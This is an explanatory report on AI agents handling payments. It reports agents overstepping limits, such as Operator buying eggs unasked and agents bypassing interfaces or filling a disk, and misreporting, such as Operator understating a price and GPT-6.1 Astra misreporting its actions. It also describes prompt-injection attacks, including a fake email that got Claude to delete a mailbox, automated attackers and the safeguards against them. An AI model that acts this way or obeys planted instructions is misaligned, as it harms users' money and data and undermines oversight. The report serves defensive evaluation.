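The most recent figures come from a separate team's paper, *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers rebuilt 363 scam websites from reported cases and added 53 legitimate ones. The scam pages contained no commands aimed at agents, and each showed a sign of fraud before the final payment or disclosure. Six models attempted 377 tasks on the scam sites, once each. In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the same models directly whether each site was a scam.

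| Model | Completed the scam | Stopped and warned the user | Identified the scam when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 88% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 98% |

The models went ahead in 28% of scams that involved a payment, but in only 2% of those that asked for credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. They never submitted a password or code that the user had supplied. This is almost the opposite of the LoginTrap result. Newer models probably explain part of the difference, and the design of the pages may also contribute. ScamWorld's pages always included a visible warning sign, while LoginTrap revised its pop-ups against test models. An attacker who did the same might succeed more than 2% of the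 time.

In 45% of the cases where a model completed a scam, it had first mentioned a specific risk. One agent questioned a $150 rental deposit to a private owner because the site said the deposit would not count towards the price, but then paid it. Agents that went ahead despite a concern usually cited the user's request as permission.

In most of these failures, the models were able to recognise a scam. The researchers added one sentence to the user's request for three of the models, "Note: some websites may be scams; check before you pay or share details." Completed payment scams fell from 34% to 2%, and the models still finished 154 of 159 legitimate tasks. Telling them that the payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference. The AgentBait study had found that safety instructions in the agent's prompt were the weakest of the defences it compared. The results may differ because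 newer models respond better to a warning, or because this warning suits these scams. Nobody adapted the scam sites to get past the warning.

The tests used a plain research framework without a commercial browser's safeguards, and they did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5.

### People fall for scams too

People fall for scams too. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that scams cost victims $442 billion in one year, with shopping scams the most common type. None of the studies above tested people on the same sites, so we can't tell from them whether a failure rate of 11% or 35% is worse than a human one.

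A person might have noticed the badly drawn logo and the wrong web address at Guardio's fake Walmart. A Wells Fargo customer might have wondered why their investment manager was using Proton Mail, and someone who didn't bank with Wells Fargo would have deleted the email. But people also skim, and few read the terms before buying. One ScamWorld agent, asked to buy an online course, followed the fine print to the terms, found a hidden subscription of $29 a month and stopped.

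An agent should have its clearest advantage over a person in checking the exact domain. A hurried person can easily misread "bankofanerica.com", but ordinary software that compares it letter by letter with a saved address will always find the difference. The models in ScamWorld made little use of the address. Only 3.2% of their warnings relied on it alone, and hiding it barely changed the results. When the researchers allowed two models to consult other websites, neither did so in 100 runs. A developer could put the comparison in fixed code and block card details on any domain that doesn't match the named shop. An unfamiliar shop may have no saved address to compare, however, and lists of known scams have gaps. Wu and colleagues cite research in which Safe Browsing flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites, after an average delay of 4.5 days.

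Agents can also find such shops without a user's help. The ScamWorld paper documents a 2026 case in which the top sponsored Google result for a television on wheels led to a fake store for the supermarket chain ALDI. The real ALDI did not sell such a television.

Scale is the harder problem for the defender's reply. People differ, so a scam that works on one customer may fail on the next. Copies of an agent share a model and much of the surrounding software, so an attacker can refine a scam on one copy in private, as Zenity Labs did with its calendar invitation. Guardio later automated this with Comet, using the agent's explanations of what looked suspicious to revise a phishing page until the agent accepted it. That took less than four minutes. The copies don't behave identically, as Comet's varying responses to the fake Walmart showed. Of the 363 ScamWorld sites, 186 deceived none of the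 six models, but 13 deceived all six.

Because an agent's users share the same software, its developer can also protect them all with one update, whereas people have to learn about each new scam separately. But the developer has to release that update, and five months after LayerX's last report, only OpenAI had a working fix for BioShocking.

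## An agent that bought eggs unasked: mistakes with no attacker

An agent can also lose a user's money even when none of the pages it reads are malicious. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, asked OpenAI's Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. Within ten minutes it had bought a dozen for $31.43, as he recounts in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). He found out when his credit card app sent him an alert.

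OpenAI had released Operator the month before, as a preview for $200-a-month subscribers. It worked in a remote browser, and Fowler had given it his logins for grocery delivery services so that it could compare prices. He hadn't considered that those accounts held his saved cards. Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price, but it switched to Instacart, and he walked away from his computer. On Instacart it chose eggs costing $13.19 and paid another $18.24 in fees and a tip. It then reported the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout page obscured some of the fees.

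### The missing confirmation

When OpenAI launched Operator, it said the agent should ask for approval before any significant action, such as submitting an order. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it had begun to tighten the confirmation requirements and improve detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask the user.

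OpenAI's own tests had already shown that the model sometimes failed to ask. The *Operator System Card* (2025), published on 23 January, describes a trial of 100 prompts resembling likely uses, run before the company added any safeguards. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date and a wrong item in a food order.

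OpenAI says confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. If that reduction applied evenly to all 13 errors, roughly one task in a hundred would still have gone wrong. In a separate test of 607 tasks, the model requested confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, and went ahead without it in about one in twelve. The safeguard worked only when the model requested confirmation. It didn't request Fowler's, and nothing else stopped the order.

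In May 2025 OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model, o3. OpenAI (2025) reported that this version asked for confirmation 94% of the time overall and every time for the financial transactions in its test set, but didn't say how many of those there were. OpenAI has since made Operator part of ChatGPT. AARP, the American organisation for older people, reports that the later agent asks before making a purchase and that OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers. Operator had similar training, and it refused 94% of a test set of high-risk tasks that included banking transactions.

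### Misunderstanding, slips and overreach

Some mistakes happen because the request is ambiguous. A user who types "pay off my credit card" probably means the whole balance, but an agent might pay only the minimum due. The user can pay the rest later, although they may owe interest by then. If the agent picks the wrong savings account for a transfer, the user can normally move the money back, but any overdraft fee charged in the meantime may be harder to recover.

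An agent can also understand the request but carry it out wrongly, by entering the wrong payee, amount or date. It might pay $840 on an $84 electricity bill. Fowler saw a similar mistake when he asked Operator for a cheaper internet plan. It told him one cost $13 a month, but the page listed "-$13", meaning $13 less than the $68 he was paying. OpenAI found that Operator usually copied long strings, such as Bitcoin wallet addresses, by reading them off a screenshot, and made mistakes doing so. A bank account number is shorter, but one wrong digit can matter as much.

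Whether the user can reverse such a mistake depends on where the money has gone. They can usually cancel a payment scheduled for the wrong date if they notice in time. An electricity supplier will generally refund an overpayment or credit it to the next bill. If the money went to a stranger, the user's bank may have to ask the other bank to return it, and the recipient may already have spent it. The system card's example of a severe mistake is transferring a large sum to the wrong party.

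In the third kind of failure, the agent goes beyond the request to achieve its goal. Suppose the user asks the agent to pay the $84 bill and the current account holds only $60. The agent could stop and ask, or it could take a cash advance on a credit card to make up the difference. The user could repay the advance but probably not recover the fee. If the agent sold shares instead, buying them back might cost more. Jake Williams, an analyst at the security research firm IANS, told Scripps News that a "rogue" agent need not be malicious. It may be doing its assigned task in a way its developer didn't anticipate.

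Operator may have misread "find" as a request to buy, or it may have overreached and bought the eggs because that would complete the job. Fowler could reconstruct only part of what happened. A more carefully worded request might have prevented a misunderstanding, but overreach calls for a limit on what the agent can spend.

### Full completion and partial credit

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark published in June by XLANG Lab and collaborators, tests agents on 108 long computer tasks. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The benchmark uses working copies of services such as email and banking, because live sites change their layouts and block bots, which makes tests hard to repeat. In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim using receipts from an inbox and charges from a bank statement, while a new email may arrive and change what the claim should contain.

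The benchmark checks the final state of each task against an average of 27 checkpoints and reports two scores. The partial score is the average credit earned per task. Full completion, called "binary completion" in the benchmark's paper, is the percentage of tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint. An agent that finishes one task perfectly and earns half the credit on another has a partial score of 75% and a full-completion score of 50%.

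For a payment, full completion is closer to what the user needs than partial credit. An agent could open the right bill, pick the right account and enter the right amount, earning most of the credit, and still send the money to the wrong payee.

In June the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% but completed only 20.6% of tasks. Later models have done better:

| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Who ran the test |
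|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | The benchmark's authors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, its developer |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not given | 72.6% | OpenAI, on the 82 tasks that work offline |

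The figures come from a leaderboard that Steel.dev maintains. An August release of the benchmark changed some tasks and their grading, so part of the gain since June may come from those changes. Steel.dev also warns against comparing the Fable 5.1 result directly with runs that used the official settings.

An agent may do better than these scores when paying an electricity bill, which takes only a few minutes. On the original OSWorld, where the median task took a person about two minutes, Opus 4.8 succeeded 83.5% of the time. Many failures also leave a task unfinished without doing any damage. But short tasks can still be difficult for agents. Of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that people could finish in under half an hour, only 11% were also easy for the agents. In one hotel booking, a pop-up kept moving between the agent's screenshot and its click, so the agent clicked where the close button had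 been.

Agents in the study could operate the software well enough, but they lost track of constraints, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped checks. When a visa application lacked financial evidence, weaker agents submitted it anyway, although they could have asked a simulated user for the documents. Agents spent less than 7% of their effort on noticing and repairing their own mistakes.

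The agents also overreached. In 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, they bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks and extracted hidden data from an application in about 14%. One agent saw that the computer had about 398 MB of disk space left, downloaded 372 MB of audio files anyway and filled the disk. Bypassing the interface may be harmless in a document editor, but a bank's payment page is also where the customer sees warnings and reviews the payee.

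### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Newer models can be much better at doing only what they are asked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, reports results from an internal safety test of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. Astra scored 2.4% (lower is better), compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI ran the test without the confirmations and automatic reviews that its products normally add. In another test, which gave models a difficult or impossible cybersecurity task, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

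OpenAI reported those results about its own model, but the UK's AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Neither organisation's cybersecurity tests involved payments, but the conflicting results suggest that good behaviour in one setting may not carry over to another.

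On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes acted without asking the user's permission, or tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had or hadn't done, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

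Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the trade-off behind these results. The new model was better at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was still difficult to build an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its permitted scope. When a payment fails, a more persistent agent is more likely to try something the user didn't authorise instead of stopping.

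The press reports don't include failure rates for GPT-6.1 Astra, so its results can't be used to calculate the risk per payment. OpenAI found the problem in testing before release. But the tests also show that a newer version can be worse at staying within its instructions, which matters to users whose agent updates automatically.

An agent's other mistakes are harder to catch when it reports its actions inaccurately. Operator understated the price of the eggs by $11.75, but Fowler knew the true figure because he had the alert from his card app and could check the order. A user who relies on the agent's summary may not notice a wrong payment until the supplier sends a reminder.

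### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent handles each payment correctly 99% of the time, and a user asks it to make two payments a month, or 24 a year. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or about 21%. At 99.9% reliability, the chance falls to about 2.4%. To keep it below 1%, the agent could make no more than about one error in 2,400 payments.

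The 99% figure is an assumption, and none of the tests above measures reliability per payment. Errors are also unlikely to be independent. An agent that misreads one supplier's bill will probably misread it again next month, and if it saves the wrong account number, every later payment to that supplier will go to the wrong account. If all 24 payments succeed or fail together, the chance of any error in a year is 1%, but an error affects every payment. With 99% reliability for each payment, the yearly chance of any error is between 1% and 24%, depending on how the errors are related. The expected number of wrong payments is 0.24 a year in every case.

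If a bank redesigns its payment page or a developer updates the model, thousands of customers' agents may start making the same mistake on the same day. That might help the developer notice the problem quickly, but it could leave the bank with many disputed payments at once.

### People make mistakes with their own bills

People forget due dates, mistype account numbers and pay the same bill twice. A person who misses one of 24 payments in a year has an error rate of about 4%, four times the rate of the hypothetical 99% agent. However, the user can pay a missed electricity bill the next day, usually with a late fee, while money sent to the wrong account may never come back. An agent could therefore make fewer mistakes than a person and still lose more money. A fair comparison would need the cost of each kind of error as well as its frequency, and the tests above don't provide that for either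 people or agents.

Many people can already pay regular bills a third way, by automatic payment through the bank or the supplier. The software pays the same payee on a set date and doesn't have to interpret a request each month. It can still pay an incorrect bill or overdraw an account, but it won't draw on another source of funds unless the customer has set one up. An agent is therefore most useful for irregular bills and new payees, where the user has no earlier payment to check the details against.

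## Claude in Chrome: how often attacks succeed in tests

Anthropic has published attack success rates for Claude in Chrome since it began testing the extension with outside users in August 2025. Its competitors publish much less. After Claude Opus 4.8 came out in May 2026, VentureBeat compared its system card, the test results Anthropic publishes with each model, with what OpenAI, Google and Meta had published. Anthropic reported prompt injection tests for four kinds of use, including browsing. OpenAI reported one, which used known attacks on connected apps, Meta reported one on a public benchmark, and VentureBeat listed none for Google. A high rate for Claude therefore doesn't show that it was less safe than other agentic browsers, which may have had similar unpublished rates.

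### Three tests in a year

For the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, all in an autonomous mode that asked for fewer confirmations than the default. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* describes one attack in which an email made to look like it came from the user's employer asked for the mailbox to be cleared and claimed that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Anthropic then added safeguards, including revised standing instructions, early classifiers and a block on financial sites.

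By November 2025 Anthropic was using an adaptive automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic counted successes as a share of the attacks the model encountered, because an agent sometimes finishes a task without opening the page that contains the attack.

The current test uses attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses. It has 129 environments and allows ten attempts in each, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026. Anthropic chose environments where the agent always sees the attack, and a program in each one checks whether the attack worked. The models run inside Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for longer office tasks, which can also control Chrome.

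| Published | Attacker and attempts | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 123 cases, attempts not given | Not given | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Automated, 100 per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | Red-teamers, 10 in each of 129 environments | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | The same | Opus 5 | 3.7% | 0% |

The July figures count individual attempts against models using extended thinking, which lets a model reason at length before it acts. Without safeguards, at least one of the ten attempts succeeded in 81 of the 129 environments against Opus 4.8 and in 11 against Opus 5. With safeguards, those numbers fell to one and zero.

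GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reported the general release on 27 August. Anthropic's announcement again gave a success rate of zero for attacks on Opus 5, and the same for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Against Claude Fable 5, 0.3% of attacks got through all the safeguards. Anthropic checked these by hand and said all were in low-severity scenarios. It has since released newer models, including Fable 5.1, so a user's extension may be running a model these figures don't cover.

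### Why the rates do not form a trend

Without safeguards, the attack success rate fell from 23.6% to 8.0%, rose to 31.5% and fell again to 3.7%. Anthropic changed the attacks, the number of attempts and the way it counted successes, so most of these changes don't show whether resistance to attacks improved or worsened.

Anthropic later tested an older model on newer attacks, which gives some idea of how much the choice of attacks affects the result. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards then available had an attack success rate of 1.4%. Against the red-teamers' attacks, the same model with the strongest safeguards from November 2025 had a rate of 16.7%, about twelve times as high. The attacks may not explain the whole increase, since the second test used extended thinking and a different grading method. But a user who relied on the 1.4% figure could have badly underestimated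 what skilled attackers could do.

The same thing happened on a smaller scale with the first safeguards. In August 2025, they cut successful attacks by about half on the main test. On a separate test of four browser-specific attack types, such as instructions hidden in a tab's title, they cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero. But against November's automated attacker, they lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%.

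Comparisons within a single test are more reliable. Opus 5 clearly resists the red-teamers' attacks better than Opus 4.8. The smaller Sonnet 5 does better than both, with an attack success rate of 0.93% without safeguards, while the rate for Mythos 5 was 29.7%. Extended thinking made Opus 4.8 more vulnerable, raising the rate from 17.8% to 31.5%. So users can't assume that attacks are less likely to succeed against a more capable model or one that thinks for longer.

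### What the safeguards do

Suppose a user asks Claude to draft replies to their email, and one message contains hidden text telling it to forward the rest of the inbox to a stranger. The attack has to get past three safeguards:

1. Claude opens the message, and a detector that Anthropic calls a probe scans the text for likely injections. If the probe flags the message, the software warns Claude to treat it with suspicion and, if necessary, to check with the user.
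2. Claude decides what to do next. Anthropic has trained it on simulated web pages containing injections, rewarding it when it identified the planted instructions and refused to follow them. Attacks that beat a current model go into the training material for later ones.
3. If Claude decides to forward the emails anyway, a classifier compares that action with the user's original request before the browser carries it out. Forwarding the inbox doesn't match a request to draft replies, so the classifier should block it.

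Claude can still follow an injection after a warning from the probe. This is a weakness, because Chen and colleagues found that models often follow injections they can recognise. The classifier can stop an action even if Claude tries to take it, but the classifier is also a model and can make mistakes.

Anthropic calls the combination of probes and action classifier "auto mode". The classifier probably accounts for most of the drop from 31.5% to 0.08%. In the retest of Opus 4.5, the probes available in November 2025 reduced the rate only from 17.6% to 16.7%. In a separate test where Opus 4.8 controlled a whole computer, probes reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 7.1% to 5.1%. They worked better in coding, where the rate fell from 7.0% to 2.1%. However, Anthropic has improved its probes since November, and the Opus 5 system card gives no browser result for probes alone.

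The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* points out that the zero for Opus 5 therefore applies only with auto mode on. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* describes the automatic screening of actions as part of the "Automatically approve" setting and suggests "Manually approve" for people who want to review every step. Manual approval may well be safer for someone who reads each request carefully, but it replaces a check that Anthropic has measured with the user's own attention, which these tests don't measure. Zenity says its attack on Claude in Chrome worked even when Claude asked before acting.

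### Gray Swan's tests

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, provides a partly independent check. It built its Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark with the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several AI developers. In a contest with 28 scenarios, participants tried to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. The benchmark uses 1,130 of their attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. It covers coding, computer use and other tools, not browsing specifically.

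The attacks come from outside Anthropic, but the company reports the results itself. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Sonnet 5. The rates were higher for other companies' models, at 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public interfaces, which may include some. That difference would tend to favour the competitors, so it doesn't explain Claude's lead.

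The Claude models rank quite differently on Gray Swan's benchmark than in the browser test. Mythos 5 was far more vulnerable than Sonnet 5 in the browser test without safeguards, but less vulnerable on Gray Swan's benchmark, where its attack success rate was 2.6%. Neither test gives a general measure of how easily a model can be tricked.

In an older Gray Swan benchmark, attackers succeeded more often when they could try repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate of 4.7% for one very strong attack, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. By July 2026 Anthropic had stopped reporting this benchmark because its models were at or near the maximum score. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, did worse when it controlled a computer through the screen. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the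 time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had worked was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test.

### From a success rate to a risk

These rates measure how often attacks succeed once the agent has encountered them. A rate of 0.5% means that about one attack in 200 succeeds. The share of all browsing sessions in which an attack succeeds should be lower, because most sessions presumably involve no attack.

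If attacks succeed independently, each with the same probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Gray Swan's single-attempt success rate for Opus 4.8 was 0.5%, which gives 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%, over 100 attacks.

| Success rate per hostile encounter | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2% | 70% | Over 99.9% |
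| 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.08% | 0.8% | 8% |

Attempts aren't independent, because some attacks suit a particular model and task and work repeatedly, while others never work. If attempts were independent, the 4.7% rate for Opus 4.5 would have grown to about 99% after 100 attempts instead of 63%. The successes against unprotected Opus 5 were similarly concentrated. About 48 of 1,290 attempts (3.7%) succeeded, all of them in 11 environments, where on average more than 40% of attempts succeeded. A user whose routine resembles one of those environments would face a much higher risk than the overall average.

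The smallest figures also rest on very little data. One success in 1,290 attempts is a rate of about 0.08%. Anthropic's help page advertises a rate below 0.08% for the Opus 4.8 configuration, but one more success would have doubled it.

Zero successful attacks in 129 environments is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any true success rate from zero up to about 2.3%. If the environments were independent and each had a chance *p* of being broken, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *p*)¹²⁹, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.3%. At that rate, 100 encounters would produce at least one success about 90% of the time.

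Using all 1,290 attempts instead of the 129 environments would lower the limit to about 0.23%, but that would treat the ten attempts in each environment as independent, and the clustering shows that they aren't. Both limits also assume that future attacks will resemble the tested ones, and the attacks on Opus 4.5 did not.

An attacker can target many people. If a million users each encountered one attack with a 0.08% success rate, about 800 attacks would succeed. A rate that looks negligible to one user could still make an attack worthwhile, particularly because planting text on a web page costs almost nothing. Not every successful attack would cause a loss, because the attacker might obtain only a few harmless details.

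The tests also leave out some routes into an account. Udinmwen (2026) reported in July, in *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions*, that a few lines of code, working through another extension in the same browser, could push Claude into tasks involving Gmail, calendars and other sensitive data. A test of instructions on web pages doesn't measure that attack. The tests also don't cover the fake shops in ScamWorld, which deceive the agent without giving it hidden instructions.

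### Attacks on live websites

Attackers have already put injections on ordinary websites. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported finding some in March 2026, and Google reported on the problem in April. Chen and colleagues based most of their test pages on injections from live websites.

To estimate a yearly risk, a user would need to know how many attacks their agent will encounter, which depends heavily on what they use it for. An agent that opens the same electricity supplier's site every month may never encounter one, but any stranger can send an attack to an agent that reads every incoming email.

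Published injections aren't necessarily good ones, and Chen and colleagues' adaptive attacker did much better than fixed text. It succeeded 31% of the time against Sonnet 5. In Anthropic's browser test, ten attempts broke the same model without safeguards in nine of 129 environments, or 7%. The gap suggests that a persistent attacker can succeed much more often than Anthropic's figure for the unprotected model implies, but it doesn't show that either result is wrong, because the tests used different tasks and numbers of attempts.

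### Can developers eliminate prompt injection?

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that the company hoped to reduce the risk over time by finding attacks with its own automated attacker and responding quickly. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned the same month that prompt injection, unlike SQL injection, may never be fully preventable. A May 2026 paper is titled *AI agents may always fall for prompt injections*.

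Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that this kind of testing catches obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying problem. He wanted much clearer limits on what an agent may do and whose instructions it should follow. In *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, Willison (2025) had called the 11.2% rate for the first version of the extension "still a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining a good case for releasing such a product without completely reliable protection.

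*The attacker moves second* (Nasr et al., 2025) used adaptive attacks to test twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their original tests, but the adaptive attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. Anthropic cites this paper in the Opus 5 system card when warning that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

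The results from July and August 2026 are the best evidence on the other side. The Decoder contrasted the zero successful attacks on Opus 5 with OpenAI's statement and suggested that Anthropic might have solved the problem for browsers. One of Anthropic's two added safeguards checks incoming content and the other checks outgoing actions, so an attack has to get past both. If each missed 5% of attacks and their failures were unrelated, only 0.25% of attacks would succeed. But the failures may be related, because a planted instruction that looks like a natural part of the user's task could get past the probe and lead to an action that seems to match the request. Wu, Hong and colleagues found that harmful requests worked best when they fitted the task.

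Anthropic also argues that its tests give attackers advantages that real criminals usually lack. The test attackers can optimise against the scenarios and try many times, whereas a criminal normally doesn't know how the target's system is set up and risks detection with each attempt. This argument is more convincing for a company's private agent than for a browser extension that anyone can buy. A criminal could rehearse on their own copy of the extension, as Zenity Labs did with Comet, although Anthropic might notice the rehearsals.

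How far the red-teamers could adapt to auto mode itself is also unclear. In the system card's adaptive tests, attackers refine their attacks by interacting with the model, but the card doesn't say whether those in the browser test could see what the probes and classifier blocked and then try again. An attack designed to beat Claude alone is a weaker test of the full product than one designed to beat all three safeguards. Anthropic has previously run live bug bounties, in which outsiders attack its latest model directly, and was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published the card.

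These results are consistent with the claim by OpenAI and the National Cyber Security Centre that prompt injection can't be eliminated. That claim is about every possible attack, while Anthropic's tests covered 129 environments. Anthropic doesn't claim to have separated instructions from data, which is how programmers prevent SQL injection. It calls prompt injection a moving target and still strongly advises against using Claude in Chrome to manage financial accounts.

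## ChatGPT Atlas: asking the user to watch and approve

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas in October 2025, it let the browser's agent work on banking sites as long as the user was watching. Anthropic had blocked financial sites during the Claude in Chrome pilot two months earlier. OpenAI warned in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that its safeguards would not stop every attack and advised users to monitor the agent. Willison complained that the main defence seemed to be expecting people to watch the agent carefully at all times.

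### The controls at launch

Atlas had some fixed limits. Its agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions or open other apps on the computer. According to Futurism's *Agent Grift*, OpenAI also kept it away from saved passwords and autofill data. But an agent can make a payment from an account the user is already logged in to without any of these, so OpenAI added three controls that involved the user.

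| Control | What triggered it | What the user saw | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-out mode | The user chose it | A session without their existing logins | Use public pages, and any account the user approved |
| Watch mode | The agent was working on a sensitive site, such as a bank's | An alert, and a pause if they stopped watching | Read, click and type while the user stayed |
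| Confirmation | The agent was about to take a consequential action, such as a purchase | A request for approval | Everything up to that action |

In logged-out mode, the agent ignored the browser's existing cookies and needed specific approval to log in to an account, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. If a planted instruction had sent it to the user's Gmail, it would have reached a login page, and it couldn't have seen the user's electricity bill either.

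Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, recommended logged-out mode for any task that didn't need the user's accounts. In a post on X, which the cryptocurrency exchange OKX reproduced, he said logged-in mode was best for narrow tasks on "very trusted sites". Even a trusted bank's pages can contain text from strangers, such as the reference on an incoming payment.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes watch mode in the agent that OpenAI later built into Atlas. Once the agent was in a logged-in email or bank account, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the task. If the user became inactive or left the conversation, the software paused the agent. OpenAI doesn't explain how it decided which sites were sensitive. A shop or supplier with the user's card on file may not have counted as sensitive, although an agent can spend money there too.

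Atlas relied on the model to ask the user for confirmation. In OpenAI's tests, the model asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, a figure the company considers an underestimate, and in every case involving a financial transaction. OpenAI had also trained it to refuse riskier tasks, such as transfers between accounts, but it refused only 89% of these, compared with 98% for the last version of Operator.

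The confirmation tests measured how often the agent made a mistake, not how it behaved under attack. An injection can state that confirmation isn't needed, as the fake employer's email did in Anthropic's pilot. In separate tests without the product's other safeguards, the model ignored 95% of irrelevant instructions based on scenarios from red-teaming, but it resisted only 67% of attacks that required it to fetch and send out private data.

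### Which controls survived

The ChatGPT desktop app, which replaced Atlas, still asks users to confirm some actions. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* lists purchases, messages, deletions and changes to account permissions among them. Before sharing sensitive information, ChatGPT must explain what it will send, where and why, even if the user has already approved the website. OpenAI also says that instructions from a website can't authorise a sensitive action. That is the right rule, but the page doesn't say how much of it ordinary software enforces.

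OpenAI's help pages for the desktop app's browser, the Chrome extension and the cloud browser don't mention watch mode. OpenAI's page *ChatGPT agent* still describes it but also says the agent is no longer available. OpenAI may have kept watch mode in some form without documenting it. But the cloud browser can continue a task after the user has turned off their phone, which is hard to reconcile with constant supervision.

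The pages don't mention logged-out mode either. The desktop app's browser and the cloud browser still offer part of its protection because they start without the logins in the user's usual browser, but the Chrome extension doesn't.

The newer products also ask for permission to use each new website. In OpenAI's Codex Chrome extension, the user can allow a site for the current chat, allow it permanently or decline. A setting marked "Elevated Risk" turns these prompts off. The cloud browser also asks by default, but it can instead check each address and ask only when one seems unsafe. In either product, giving the agent access to a bank's website shouldn't count as approval for a payment there.

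### A model trained to attack the agent

In December 2025 OpenAI updated Atlas after its own automated attacker had found a new class of prompt injections. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a language model to find them. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. The attacker's goals included getting the agent to send emails or make bank transactions. The process has five steps:

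1. The attacker drafts an injection.
2. A simulator runs the agent to see how it would behave if it encountered the injection.
3. The simulator sends the attacker a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
4. The attacker revises the injection and runs the simulation again, several times if necessary, before settling on a final version.
5. OpenAI trains the agent to ignore the attacks that beat it, then releases the improved model.

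The detailed record matters because an attack may need many steps to succeed. If the agent follows an injection for 30 steps and then stops, the attacker learns very little from a result of "failed", but can see in the record what the agent was thinking when it stopped. OpenAI says its attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. The attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

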